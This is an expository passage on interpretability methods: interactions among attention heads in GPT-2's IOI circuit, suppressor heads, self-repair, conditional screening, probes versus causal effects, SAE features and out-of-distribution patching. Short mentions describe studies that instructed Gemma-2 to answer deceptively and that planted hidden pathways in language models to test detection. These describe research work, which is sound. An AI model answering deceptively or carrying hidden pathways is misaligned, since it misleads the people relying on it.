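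With XOR, removing any one input from the complete set raises the error from 0 to ½, so noising one input at a time would find all three. XOR is hard only for methods that start with all inputs corrupted and restore them. The three-component OR from earlier is the reverse case, because removing any one or two of its components has no effect.

Noising can still miss the inputs to an XOR if the researcher averages the signed change in output over the dataset. Removing an input moves the average output from 1 to ½ when the right answer is 1, and from 0 to ½ when it is 0, so the changes cancel across a balanced dataset. Measuring the error avoids this, as does a logit difference that always subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's.

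### Why one signed number per pair is not enough

Researchers often summarize how two components cooperate with a single number, reading a positive value as synergy and a negative value as redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues show that this approach fails for XOR. Some of these scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, return zero for XOR because they use only the pair's own term.

Some interaction measures, such as the Shapley interaction index, average the pair's interaction over contexts with and without the third input. Without the third input, the interaction is 0. With it, the interaction is +½ if the right output is 1 and −½ if the right output is 0, so the average is +¼ or −¼. The same two inputs would look synergistic in the first case and redundant in the second, although the mechanism is the same.

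One alternative is to report each component's uniqueness, redundancy and synergy, which compare the gain from adding it alone with its smallest and largest gains. When gain is measured as reduction in error, each XOR input has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy ½, so its entire contribution is synergy.

This does separate cases that a pair score can't distinguish. But the problem comes partly from stopping at pairs, since the signed three-way term is ±½ and would have revealed the combination. Aghilar and colleagues describe XOR as an exact failure in a minimal case, not a general impossibility. The three numbers also don't show which other components a component depends on.

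The method estimates uniqueness and synergy much better than redundancy. On synthetic data with eight inputs whose roles were known, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true uniqueness of each input, 0.91 with the true synergy of each pair, and 0.26 with the true redundancy of each pair.

### All 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the method to ten heads from the IOI circuit. For each of the 1,024 possible subsets, they left the heads in the subset running, replaced the outputs of the rest of the ten with averages over three-name sentences, and measured the logit difference. They used 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five different samples.

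For each pair of heads, synergy is the largest positive interaction between them across all contexts, and redundancy is the largest negative one. Synergy defined this way corresponds to a negative interaction in the ablation experiments above.

| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
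| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Induction and S-inhibition heads have the highest average synergy, which agrees with the negative interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. The most redundant pair is duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5, which signal the same repeated token in different ways. Name movers reinforce each other in some contexts and are redundant in others, so the two effects would partly cancel in a single signed score.

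The claim about the strongest pair is less reliable. Aghilar and colleagues name induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3, whose synergy minus redundancy is 0.193. But the average for induction and S-inhibition pairs is 0.380, so at least one of the other three pairs must be stronger. The most likely candidate is 5.5 with 8.6, which had by far the largest interaction in the ablation data.

They also highlight three heads as nearly invisible to "first-order patching" despite their high synergy. Their first-order score is the gain from letting one head run while the other nine stay ablated. This differs from both standard scores:

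| Head | Gain with the other nine ablated | Noising score (rank of 144) | Denoising score (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.05 | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) |
| 10.0 | −0.24 | 0.38 (10) | 0.82 (3) |
| 4.11 | −0.02 | 0.45 (7) | 0.00 (62) |

An ordinary noising search would find all three heads. The gap is widest for head 9.9 because denoising inserts its output from the clean run, where S-inhibition heads had already steered it toward "Mary". In Aghilar and colleagues' experiment, head 9.9 instead recomputes its output with the four S-inhibition heads ablated.

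The first-order score also depends on which heads are in the set. When Aghilar and colleagues expanded the set to 26 heads, head 8.6's score fell from 0.47 to 0.02 and its synergy rose from 1.35 to 2.57. The larger set includes more of the heads that detect repetition, so head 8.6 receives less information about repetition when all the other heads in the set are ablated.

High synergy comes from the most favorable of hundreds of contexts, so it is easy to overinterpret. It shows that a head can contribute more under some combination of ablations, but that combination may be unlike anything in the intact model. The published summaries also don't isolate three-way effects, so they don't show that GPT-2 contains anything like XOR.

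### How common such combinations are

Serial dependence probably isn't unique to IOI. In the Greater-Than task, four of the six pairs among GPT-2 small's first four MLPs have negative interactions. In a single-cell model studied by Kendiukhov, the joint effect of three features was below the sum of their individual effects in 94% of cases, as it would be for components that need each other. Kendiukhov reports almost no synergy in this model, but that refers to joint effects above the sum, which occurred in only 0.14% of cases.

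Some evidence also suggests that synergistic heads matter for difficult tasks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a 2026 review, describes a study that estimated synergy between pairs of heads from the size of their outputs at each token. Ablating the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant ones. However, two heads can jointly carry information that the model never uses, so synergy in their activity isn't the same as synergy in their effect.

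In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) disabled random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted two models of the effects, one with interactions between heads and one without, and used each to choose which heads to prune. Pruning with the interaction model preserved more accuracy on history questions. This shows that interactions matter, but the benefit could come from redundancy as easily as from synergy.

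Other results suggest that additive effects are usually enough. Chen and colleagues found that additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections in all three tasks they studied. However, they count any connection that both searches find as additive, which can include connections that interact moderately.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search that ignored interactions between heads found five important math heads about as well as ProxySPEX did. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget and searched 96 of the 1,024 heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found redundancy rather than synergy among triples of first-layer heads. This evidence is weaker because it comes from an approximation based on shared information, with no ablations.

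The best evidence about pure three-way effects comes from Butler and colleagues' work on inputs. They estimated the largest interactions among words or image patches in 20 examples from each of two tasks. For a typical large interaction, more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one member were also among the largest. A pure three-way effect, such as XOR, would have none of these smaller interactions, so pure effects seem rare, at least among inputs.

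The same result doesn't rule out components that all need each other. Butler and colleagues average over random subsets. In a three-way AND, each component matters when the other two are present, which is a quarter of the time, so the single and pairwise terms are as large as the three-way term. A researcher who ablates random subsets can therefore detect these components from their average effects, even though adding them one or two at a time to a fully corrupted run would show nothing.

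## Components that suppress the behavior

Suppressors push the model's output away from the behavior, so ablating one improves the model's score. Backups and dependent components help produce the behavior, though their help may appear only under certain conditions. The IOI circuit has two suppressors, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit that the name movers raise. Overlooking a suppressor also makes the scores of the components it opposes misleading.

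### A promoter and its suppressor

Suppose a model's score is 3A − 2AB, where A and B are each 1 when active and 0 when ablated. A adds 3 to the score. B subtracts 2, but only while A is active.

| Components active | Score | Change from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | – |
| B only | 0 | Costs 1 |
| A only | 3 | Gains 2 |
| Neither | 0 | Costs 1 |

The two single effects are 1 and −2, which sum to −1. If they were additive, removing both components would raise the score by 1. Removing both actually lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − (−1) = +2.

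A alone scores 3, but its removal score is only 1 because removing A also ends B's suppression. Noising therefore underestimates A, and denoising misses B because B has no effect alone. Keeping only the components with positive scores leaves a circuit containing just A, which scores three times as high as the full model.

Two backups also have a positive interaction, so the sign of the interaction can't distinguish a backup from a suppressor. B's own effect distinguishes them because it goes from −2 in the intact model to 0 once A is removed, whereas a backup's effect in the OR toy goes from 0 to 1.

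### The negative name movers

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence it does the same to "Mary", because the name movers are predicting a word that is already in the prompt. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on predictions across a large sample of web text.

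Head 10.7 reduces the model's prediction errors overall, even though it hurts performance on IOI. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. One theory is that they limit overconfidence, and removing the direct effect of 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. Another is that they correct earlier heads that copy words too readily.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues report denoising scores (PIEs) of −0.8 and −1.6 for the two negative name movers. B in the toy example scored zero alone, but these heads score below zero because patching inserts the outputs they computed in the clean run, where there was a prediction of "Mary" to suppress.

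How much heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the behavior depends on the rest of the circuit. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves their scores, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10, presumably because the name movers then favor "Mary" less strongly. Ablating both 8.6, a promoter, and 10.7, a suppressor, would therefore lower the logit difference by 1.21 − 0.62 = 0.59, even though their single scores of 1.21 and −1.25 nearly cancel.

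Ablating the three name movers changes 10.7's effect from −1.25 to +0.27. This interaction of +1.52 is larger than the +1.06 for all eight documented backups combined. It may help explain why name mover 9.9 scores so much lower by noising than by denoising. In the three-name prompt, 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend back to, so it can't counteract the restored output of 9.9. In the clean prompt, 10.7 can counteract 9.9's output, and ablating 9.9 also removes some of that counteracting effect.

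### Losing suppressors by averaging

The simplest way to miss a suppressor is to keep only the top of a signed ranking, but averaging can hide one even from an analyst who checks both ends of the ranking. Copy suppression, for example, helps when repeating a word would be a mistake and hurts when repeating it would be correct. A head that raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

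Averaging over components has a similar result. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the examples in a prompt. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labeled A or B under a hidden rule, then asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang intervened on single heads to sort them into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which oppose it. The table shows how replacing each group's outputs with zero changed the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one on 500 new prompts.

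| Rules | Pythia model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy without cancellers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and equality | 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | +6.8 |
| Thresholds and equality | 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | +2.4 |
| Thresholds and equality | 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +4.6 |
| Divisibility | 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | +3.4 |
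| Divisibility | 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | +3.6 |
| Divisibility | 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | +3.6 |

In the first row, a researcher who ablated all 14 heads together would conclude that they don't matter, because their effects cancel. The joint effects are within 0.09 of the sums of the individual effects, so the cancellation is mostly additive, unlike in the toy example. Signed scores for single heads would reveal it.

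The cancellation is exact when outputs are replaced with zeros, but replacing them with averages gives a joint effect of −0.17. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than the log-probabilities, because the intact models were right only 55% to 61% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and because removing the writers with average replacement also raised accuracy on all three divisibility tasks.

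A head's role can also change between tasks. When Wang removed the first row's cancellers on an antonym task, the logit of the right answer fell by 1.56. Averaging the scores over both tasks would hide much of what these heads do on each.

### Ablation as a dose

To test their claim that apparent self-repair comes from suppressors suppressing less, Ahmad and colleagues changed important components gradually instead of removing them.

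They gave four language models matched true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron has the value *a* on one statement and *a′* on its opposite, setting it to *v* is a dose of

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a′* − *a*),

where *m* is the midpoint of *a* and *a′*. This gives the scale described earlier, from +1 for the clean value to −1 for the opposite one.

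At each dose, they measured the contribution of later units, which were mostly single neurons. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement, computed in a model with the matching dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. This fall, *E*, is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

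*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*.

"Own" is the unit's contribution with the core at its midpoint, and *γ* is the change in its contribution per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative *γ* a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive *γ* is a relay, and its contribution falls as the signal weakens.

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and *γ* is −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and about zero with the core reversed. Someone who ablated the core by setting it to the midpoint would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might call the neuron a backup, even though it still opposes the right verdict.

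Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero after a correction for multiple tests. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose these for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a held-out *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly linear. A quadratic curve predicted the new points better, although it barely changed the slopes. Beyond −1 the responses level off, so the law applies only between −1 and +1.

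The same test on IOI used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to make the opposite prompt. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest and about 70% of the combined slope of the seven. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response because it receives the name movers' signal largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues also fixed 10.7 at its value for the swapped prompt, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight.

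### Whether repair is released or recruited

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair occurs because components that were already opposing the behavior oppose it less, not because spare components switch on. The large change in head 10.7 after the name movers are removed supports this conclusion, as does McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two negative name movers account for 39% of self-repair on IOI, measured by heads' direct contributions to the logit difference. Changes in normalization, another suggested cause, explained at most 4.5% of the rise that Ahmad and colleagues checked, although they replaced the core's value and did not test deletion.

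Reduced suppression doesn't fully explain how some heads change when the name movers are removed. A suppressor that merely stops suppressing can raise its contribution only to zero, but in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, head 11.2 goes from hurting the answer to helping it. Head 10.2 also becomes more helpful, though it didn't hurt the answer before.

The linear law is compatible with new support too, because a negative slope doesn't require a negative contribution. Another Mistral neuron has an own value of +0.095 and a *γ* of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and +0.19 with the core reversed. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup that takes over gradually. It helps to separate three patterns:

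| Pattern | Contribution in the intact model | As the main component weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Released suppressor | Negative | Rises steadily toward zero |
| Gradual backup | Near zero or positive | Rises steadily from the start |
| Backup that switches on | Near zero | Stays flat, then rises |

The law describes the first two patterns. The third would contradict it, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled it out. Their lines are also averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a backup switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly. A better test would be to take small steps away from the clean value and examine one prompt at a time.

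McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the names and negative heads attend more to them. The name movers therefore suppress the backups in the intact model. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend more to the names and give the answer support that it didn't have before.

The evidence for a linear response comes from ten IOI heads and one true-or-false task, read at a single word. Release seems to be a large part of self-repair on IOI, but it is premature to treat every backup as a suppressor.

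The distinction matters when disabling a behavior because, once the main component is ablated, ablating an active backup weakens the behavior further, while ablating a still-active suppressor strengthens it. The sign of the conditional effect shows which will happen.

### Scoring suppressors in practice

It is best to rank ablation effects by absolute value and report the sign of each. On IOI, this puts head 10.7 above every head that helps. The signs are essential because an absolute ranking can select very different groups of heads, which would be indistinguishable without them. When Wang took the top 20 heads in each model this way, the lists for the threshold and equality rules included 9 of the 14 known cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the divisibility rules included 1 of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers.

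An average effect should be reported with the share of prompts on which the effect is positive, or with separate averages for different kinds of prompt. Averaging the absolute effects also keeps positive and negative effects from canceling, but random variation inflates this average, so it needs to be compared with the same average for components that have no role in the task.

Absolute values work less well for the many small contributions that neurons write directly to the logits. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across 18 models, the total contribution against the predicted word was typically seven times the net contribution for it. In one of these models, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute total.

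Most of this opposition doesn't seem to come from dedicated suppressors. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppressed a rival word and found none. Ranking components by absolute rather than signed contribution also gave less specific results. Removing the top 16 by absolute contribution lowered the predicted word's logit by 2.9 times the average change in other logits, compared with 5.1 times for the signed ranking.

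Varying the strength of an ablation helps show whether a component is being released or recruited. A researcher can move the main component from its clean value to its corrupted value in several steps and record the later components' signed contributions at each step. It also helps to check where a standard ablation falls on this scale. Replacing head 9.9's output with its average put it outside the range between its clean and corrupted values on 8% of IOI prompt pairs, compared with 40% for head 9.6.

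Finally, the researcher has to decide what the circuit should explain. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, has two measures that reflect this choice. Both compare the circuit's score with the full model's over a range of circuit sizes. CPR rewards a high score, so it favors components that help. CMD penalizes distance from the model's score in either direction. In the toy example, A alone scores 3 and does well on CPR, but only A and B together match the model's score of 1, which is best under CMD.

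The benchmark ranks components by absolute value when it computes CMD. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) warn that this can penalize a method for correctly detecting negative components. In the toy example, B has the larger absolute removal score, so the first circuit would contain only B and score 0.

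A researcher who wants to know what produces the behavior can leave suppressors out, but should report it if the resulting circuit outperforms the model. A circuit meant to explain the exact strength of the model's preference for "Mary" has to include head 10.7.

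## Components whose activations are correlated

Correlated activations can mislead researchers who select components without intervening on them, before any ablation. Many studies run a model on ordinary inputs, record the activations, and keep the components whose activity best predicts a label or the model's answer. These observational scores have the same problem as marginal scores in regression, because the effects of other components that tend to be active at the same time can raise or lower a component's score.

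Ablation avoids this problem, but it can put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

### Proxies and hidden variables

*Conditional Sure Independence Screening* (Barut, Fan and Verhasselt, 2012) gives two examples with 2,000 variables, one in which irrelevant variables score high and one in which a relevant variable scores zero.

In the example with misleadingly high scores, *y* = 10*x*₁ + *x*₂₀₀₀ + noise. The first 1,999 variables all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and *x*₂₀₀₀ is independent of them. The covariance with the outcome is 10 for *x*₁, 1 for *x*₂₀₀₀, and 9 for each of the 1,998 irrelevant variables, because they are proxies for *x*₁. The irrelevant variables therefore all rank above *x*₂₀₀₀, which is relevant.

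In the other example, the first five variables have coefficients of 3, *x*₆ has a coefficient of −7.5, and the rest are irrelevant. All pairs have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of *x*₆ with the outcome is −7.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 0, so its marginal score is zero even though its coefficient is the largest in magnitude. The table gives each variable's score alone and after adjusting for five others, ignoring sampling error.

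| Variable | True coefficient | Score alone | Score given *x*₁ to *x*₅ | Score given five irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ to *x*₅ | 3 | 5.25 | – | 3.64 |
| *x*₆ | −7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −5.36 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 3.75 | −1.07 | 1.07 |

Adjusting for the five relevant variables reveals *x*₆ completely. Adjusting for five irrelevant variables also helps, because all the variables share a common source of variation and any five capture much of it. The adjustment lowers the correlation among the remaining variables from 0.5 to 0.14.

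These examples need carefully chosen coefficients, but the correlations can be simple and weak. *A note on marginal correlation based screening* (Dutta and Roy, 2017) used an autoregressive structure, in which correlation fades with distance along a sequence. Neighbors had a correlation of 0.25, and the coefficients of *x*₁ and *x*₃ were −0.8 and 12.8. These values made the score of *x*₁ exactly zero, and *x*₁ fell outside the top half of the ranking in 44% to 62% of simulations, about as often as expected by chance.

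In the second example, every pair of variables had a correlation of only 0.1. Four relevant variables had a covariance of 1 with the outcome, while every irrelevant variable had a covariance of 4. With 100 observations and 200 variables, each of the four ranked outside the top half 54% to 68% of the time. With 1,000 observations and 2,000 variables, that rose to 96% or 97%, because more data brings the estimated ranking closer to the true marginal ranking, which places the irrelevant variables above these four. In both examples, one coefficient was 16 times the size of the others, so the risk of missing a relevant variable is greatest for weak variables that correlate with a dominant one.

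### Conditional screening

Barut and colleagues' remedy is to score each variable after accounting for those already known to matter:

1. Choose a conditioning set of known variables.
2. For each remaining variable, fit a regression of the outcome on the conditioning set plus that variable.
3. Record the variable's coefficient, or how much it improves the fit.
4. Shuffle the candidates' values across observations, leaving the conditioning set alone, and repeat steps 2 and 3. The shuffled candidates have no real connection to the outcome, so their scores show how large a score can get by chance.
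5. Keep the variables that score above a high percentile of the shuffled scores, such as the 99th.

CoAx does something similar by intervention, since it removes the known heads and then rescores the rest.

With 100 observations, marginal ranking typically had to keep 1,995 variables to include *x*₆, whereas conditional screening ranked it first among the remaining candidates. The shuffled threshold always kept *x*₆, but also kept 175 irrelevant variables on average.

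The choice of conditioning set matters because the method has the sure screening property only if every remaining relevant variable is still sufficiently correlated with the outcome after the adjustment. Barut and colleagues tested this with 200 observations of 10,000 variables, of which 2,000 were correlated and six were relevant. The table gives the median number of variables a researcher would have to keep to include all the relevant ones not already in the conditioning set.

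| Conditioning set | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2,038 | 2,193 |
| Two relevant variables | 6 | 75 | 423 |
| Two relevant and two irrelevant | 6 | 152 | 868 |
| Four irrelevant | 44 | 1,322 | 1,716 |

They conclude that conditioning helped in every case, but their results include exceptions. Conditioning on four irrelevant variables made the ranking slightly worse when the variables were uncorrelated. When the outcome was binary, it raised the median from 24 to 309.

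Barut and colleagues also applied conditional screening to the leukemia data that Fan and Lv used. They started from two genes that earlier work had linked to the disease type, and the method added one more. A classifier using these three genes misclassified one of the 34 test patients, the same number as Fan and Lv's classifier with 16 genes. Barut and colleagues suspect that the third gene had gone unnoticed because one of the known genes is correlated with so many others.

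A researcher who doesn't know any relevant variables in advance can start with those that have the strongest marginal scores. Weng, Feng and Qiao's *Regularization After Retention in Ultrahigh Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (2013) keeps those variables and then fits a lasso that penalizes only the others. This requires a threshold above the score of every irrelevant variable. In the *x*₆ example, any threshold between 3.75 and 5.25 would keep exactly the first five variables, the ones needed to reveal *x*₆. If the threshold is too low, some irrelevant variables are kept, and the lasso can't remove them because it doesn't penalize them. Weng and colleagues therefore add a third step that penalizes the retained variables.

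Conditioning needs extra care in a network because components feed into each other. If an induction head affects the answer only through the S-inhibition heads, adjusting for those heads' activations will make the induction head look irrelevant. A low conditional score can therefore mean that a component acts through the components being conditioned on.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

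The most common observational tool in interpretability is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. Later layers may also not use the information.

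The reverse can happen too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that covered the objects affected the answer, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily, but patching the same parts had little effect.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a truth probe with the features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 100 features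 in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

Ablating 16 features from both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The shared features would be expected to flip more answers, since one of the lists already measured how sensitive the answer was to each feature. Alignment with the probe was much better than chance at finding features that affect the answer, but it missed most of the features to which the answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features chosen by a method that also took account of how strongly each feature activated flipped 17.6%.

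A feature's effect on the output can also differ from what activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature that activates on the word "primary" but barely promotes related words when they amplify it. Another feature makes the model write about hair, but none of the hair-related words it promotes are among the words that activate it most strongly. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, their score for steering Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

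### Attention heads that fire together

Correlations between components' activations can also suggest groups to test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives three reasons why heads might be active together, which activations alone can't distinguish. The heads may carry out a function jointly, respond to the same earlier component without contributing much, or add a similar bias that the rest of the network offsets.

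Xu measured how sharply each head focused its attention on each of 2,000 inputs, and clustered heads whose attention tended to be sharply focused on the same inputs. Xu then set one cluster's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads. Loss in the table is the model's prediction error, so an increase means damage.

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss | Average change for random heads |
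|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu counts the first four as successes. The clearest is OLMo on natural text, where ablating the cluster reduced accuracy from 28% to 10%. But the cluster was in the model's first two layers, and the random heads apparently came from any layer, so some of the difference between their effects may be due to depth. The two synthetic tests drew random heads from the same layers as the cluster, and the cluster's effect was only about two standard deviations beyond the random heads' average. OLMo also answered just 1% of the synthetic questions correctly before any ablation.

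OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Xu found a cluster in it only after grouping the inputs by their route through the model. The cluster's correlations were well above chance, but ablating the cluster reduced the loss, which Xu calls a failure in the wrong direction.

The evidence is mixed, because on the same inputs the right token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell slightly, and both count as damage under Xu's criteria. However, a raw logit is a weak measure, since lowering every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Pythia result on natural text is weaker for the same reason, since the right token's logit fell by 3 but the loss hardly changed. Accuracy did fall by 7 percentage points there.

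Each test covers only one cluster, so the study can't show that heads with stronger correlations have larger joint effects. But it supports Xu's main conclusion that co-activation can suggest a circuit but can't confirm one. Xu found the same for attention patterns during training. Early in OLMo's training, ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy before their characteristic pattern had formed. In Pythia, a group of heads had a sharp pattern at a stage when ablating the group did no damage.

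### Features that split or duplicate a concept

SAE features can correlate because of how researchers build the SAE. A larger SAE often splits one concept into several narrower features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no general punctuation feature.

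Splitting a feature lowers single-component scores even when the researcher measures them by intervening. Suppose ablating the punctuation feature would lower the average score by 1.2. If three features each handle a third of the inputs instead, ablating any one of them lowers the average by only 0.4. A researcher using a threshold of 0.5 would reject all three, although ablating them together would still lower the score by 1.2. The same happens if three duplicates are active together and each contributes 0.4. The effects are additive in both cases, so checking for interactions wouldn't reveal the problem.

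*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) addresses this by adding features that point in a similar direction to the highest-scoring features. This improved the average steering success rate in all 24 comparisons, but by less than 2 percentage points in most of them. The largest gain was 4.5 points, when steering Llama-2-7B away from toxic text. Low-scoring neighbors therefore seem to contain a little useful signal.

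Features with similar directions can still behave differently. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with known features. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features that closely matched a true feature's direction never activated when that feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, the same was true of 2 out of 22.

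An SAE can also distort the features themselves. In absorption, a general feature may fail to activate on inputs that a more specific feature already covers. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how an SAE with too few features may mix correlated concepts into one feature. Ablating a mixed feature affects both concepts, and no choice of threshold can separate them.

### Activations the model never produces

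Intervening on a component removes its correlation with other components, but can create an impossible combination of activations. Statisticians have the same problem with permutation importance, which shuffles one input variable and measures how much worse a trained model's predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status separately from gender produces records of pregnant men.

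In their simulations, five variables had equal coefficients, and two of the five had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and small neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a variable with a larger coefficient. This didn't happen with linear models. The forests and networks had little training data in which the two correlated variables had very different values, so their predictions for such combinations were unreliable.

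The analogy with ablation is imperfect. Hooker and Mentch wanted to learn about the relationship the model had estimated, so strange predictions were errors. An interpretability researcher studies the network itself, and the network's response to a strange activation is one of its real properties, but that response may not show how the network handles ordinary prompts.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching easily produces such activations. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that some patch will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with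 the neurons' axes, so that each neuron's range doesn't depend on the other's value.

An unusual activation created by a patch is harmless if later layers ignore how it differs from ordinary activations. But if it triggers a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, the patch can produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every normal prompt in the test set.

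On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures of the distance between a patched activation and natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying patches that had succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen did better by restricting later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

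They then applied the range test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one experiment on subject-verb agreement, but that experiment deliberately kept the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary patching of the smaller models therefore seems to succeed through the wrong mechanism only rarely, although the test can miss unusual combinations.

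### Conditioning, grouping or intervening

Conditioning on known components gives each candidate its own score, but the estimate becomes less precise as the candidate's correlation with those components rises. If they predict a share *R*² of the candidate's variance, the standard error of its coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *R*²), other things being equal. At a correlation of 0.9 with one known component, a candidate requires about five times as many prompts as an uncorrelated one for the same precision, and at 0.99 it requires about 50 times as many. If a candidate exactly duplicates a known component, more data cannot separate their effects.

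Components this similar are better tested together, as one unit. In Xu's earlier *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating four heads together cut accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, while ablating a control group of four heads from the same layer changed almost nothing. Ablating the original four one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, which adds up to far less than the joint drop of 69.

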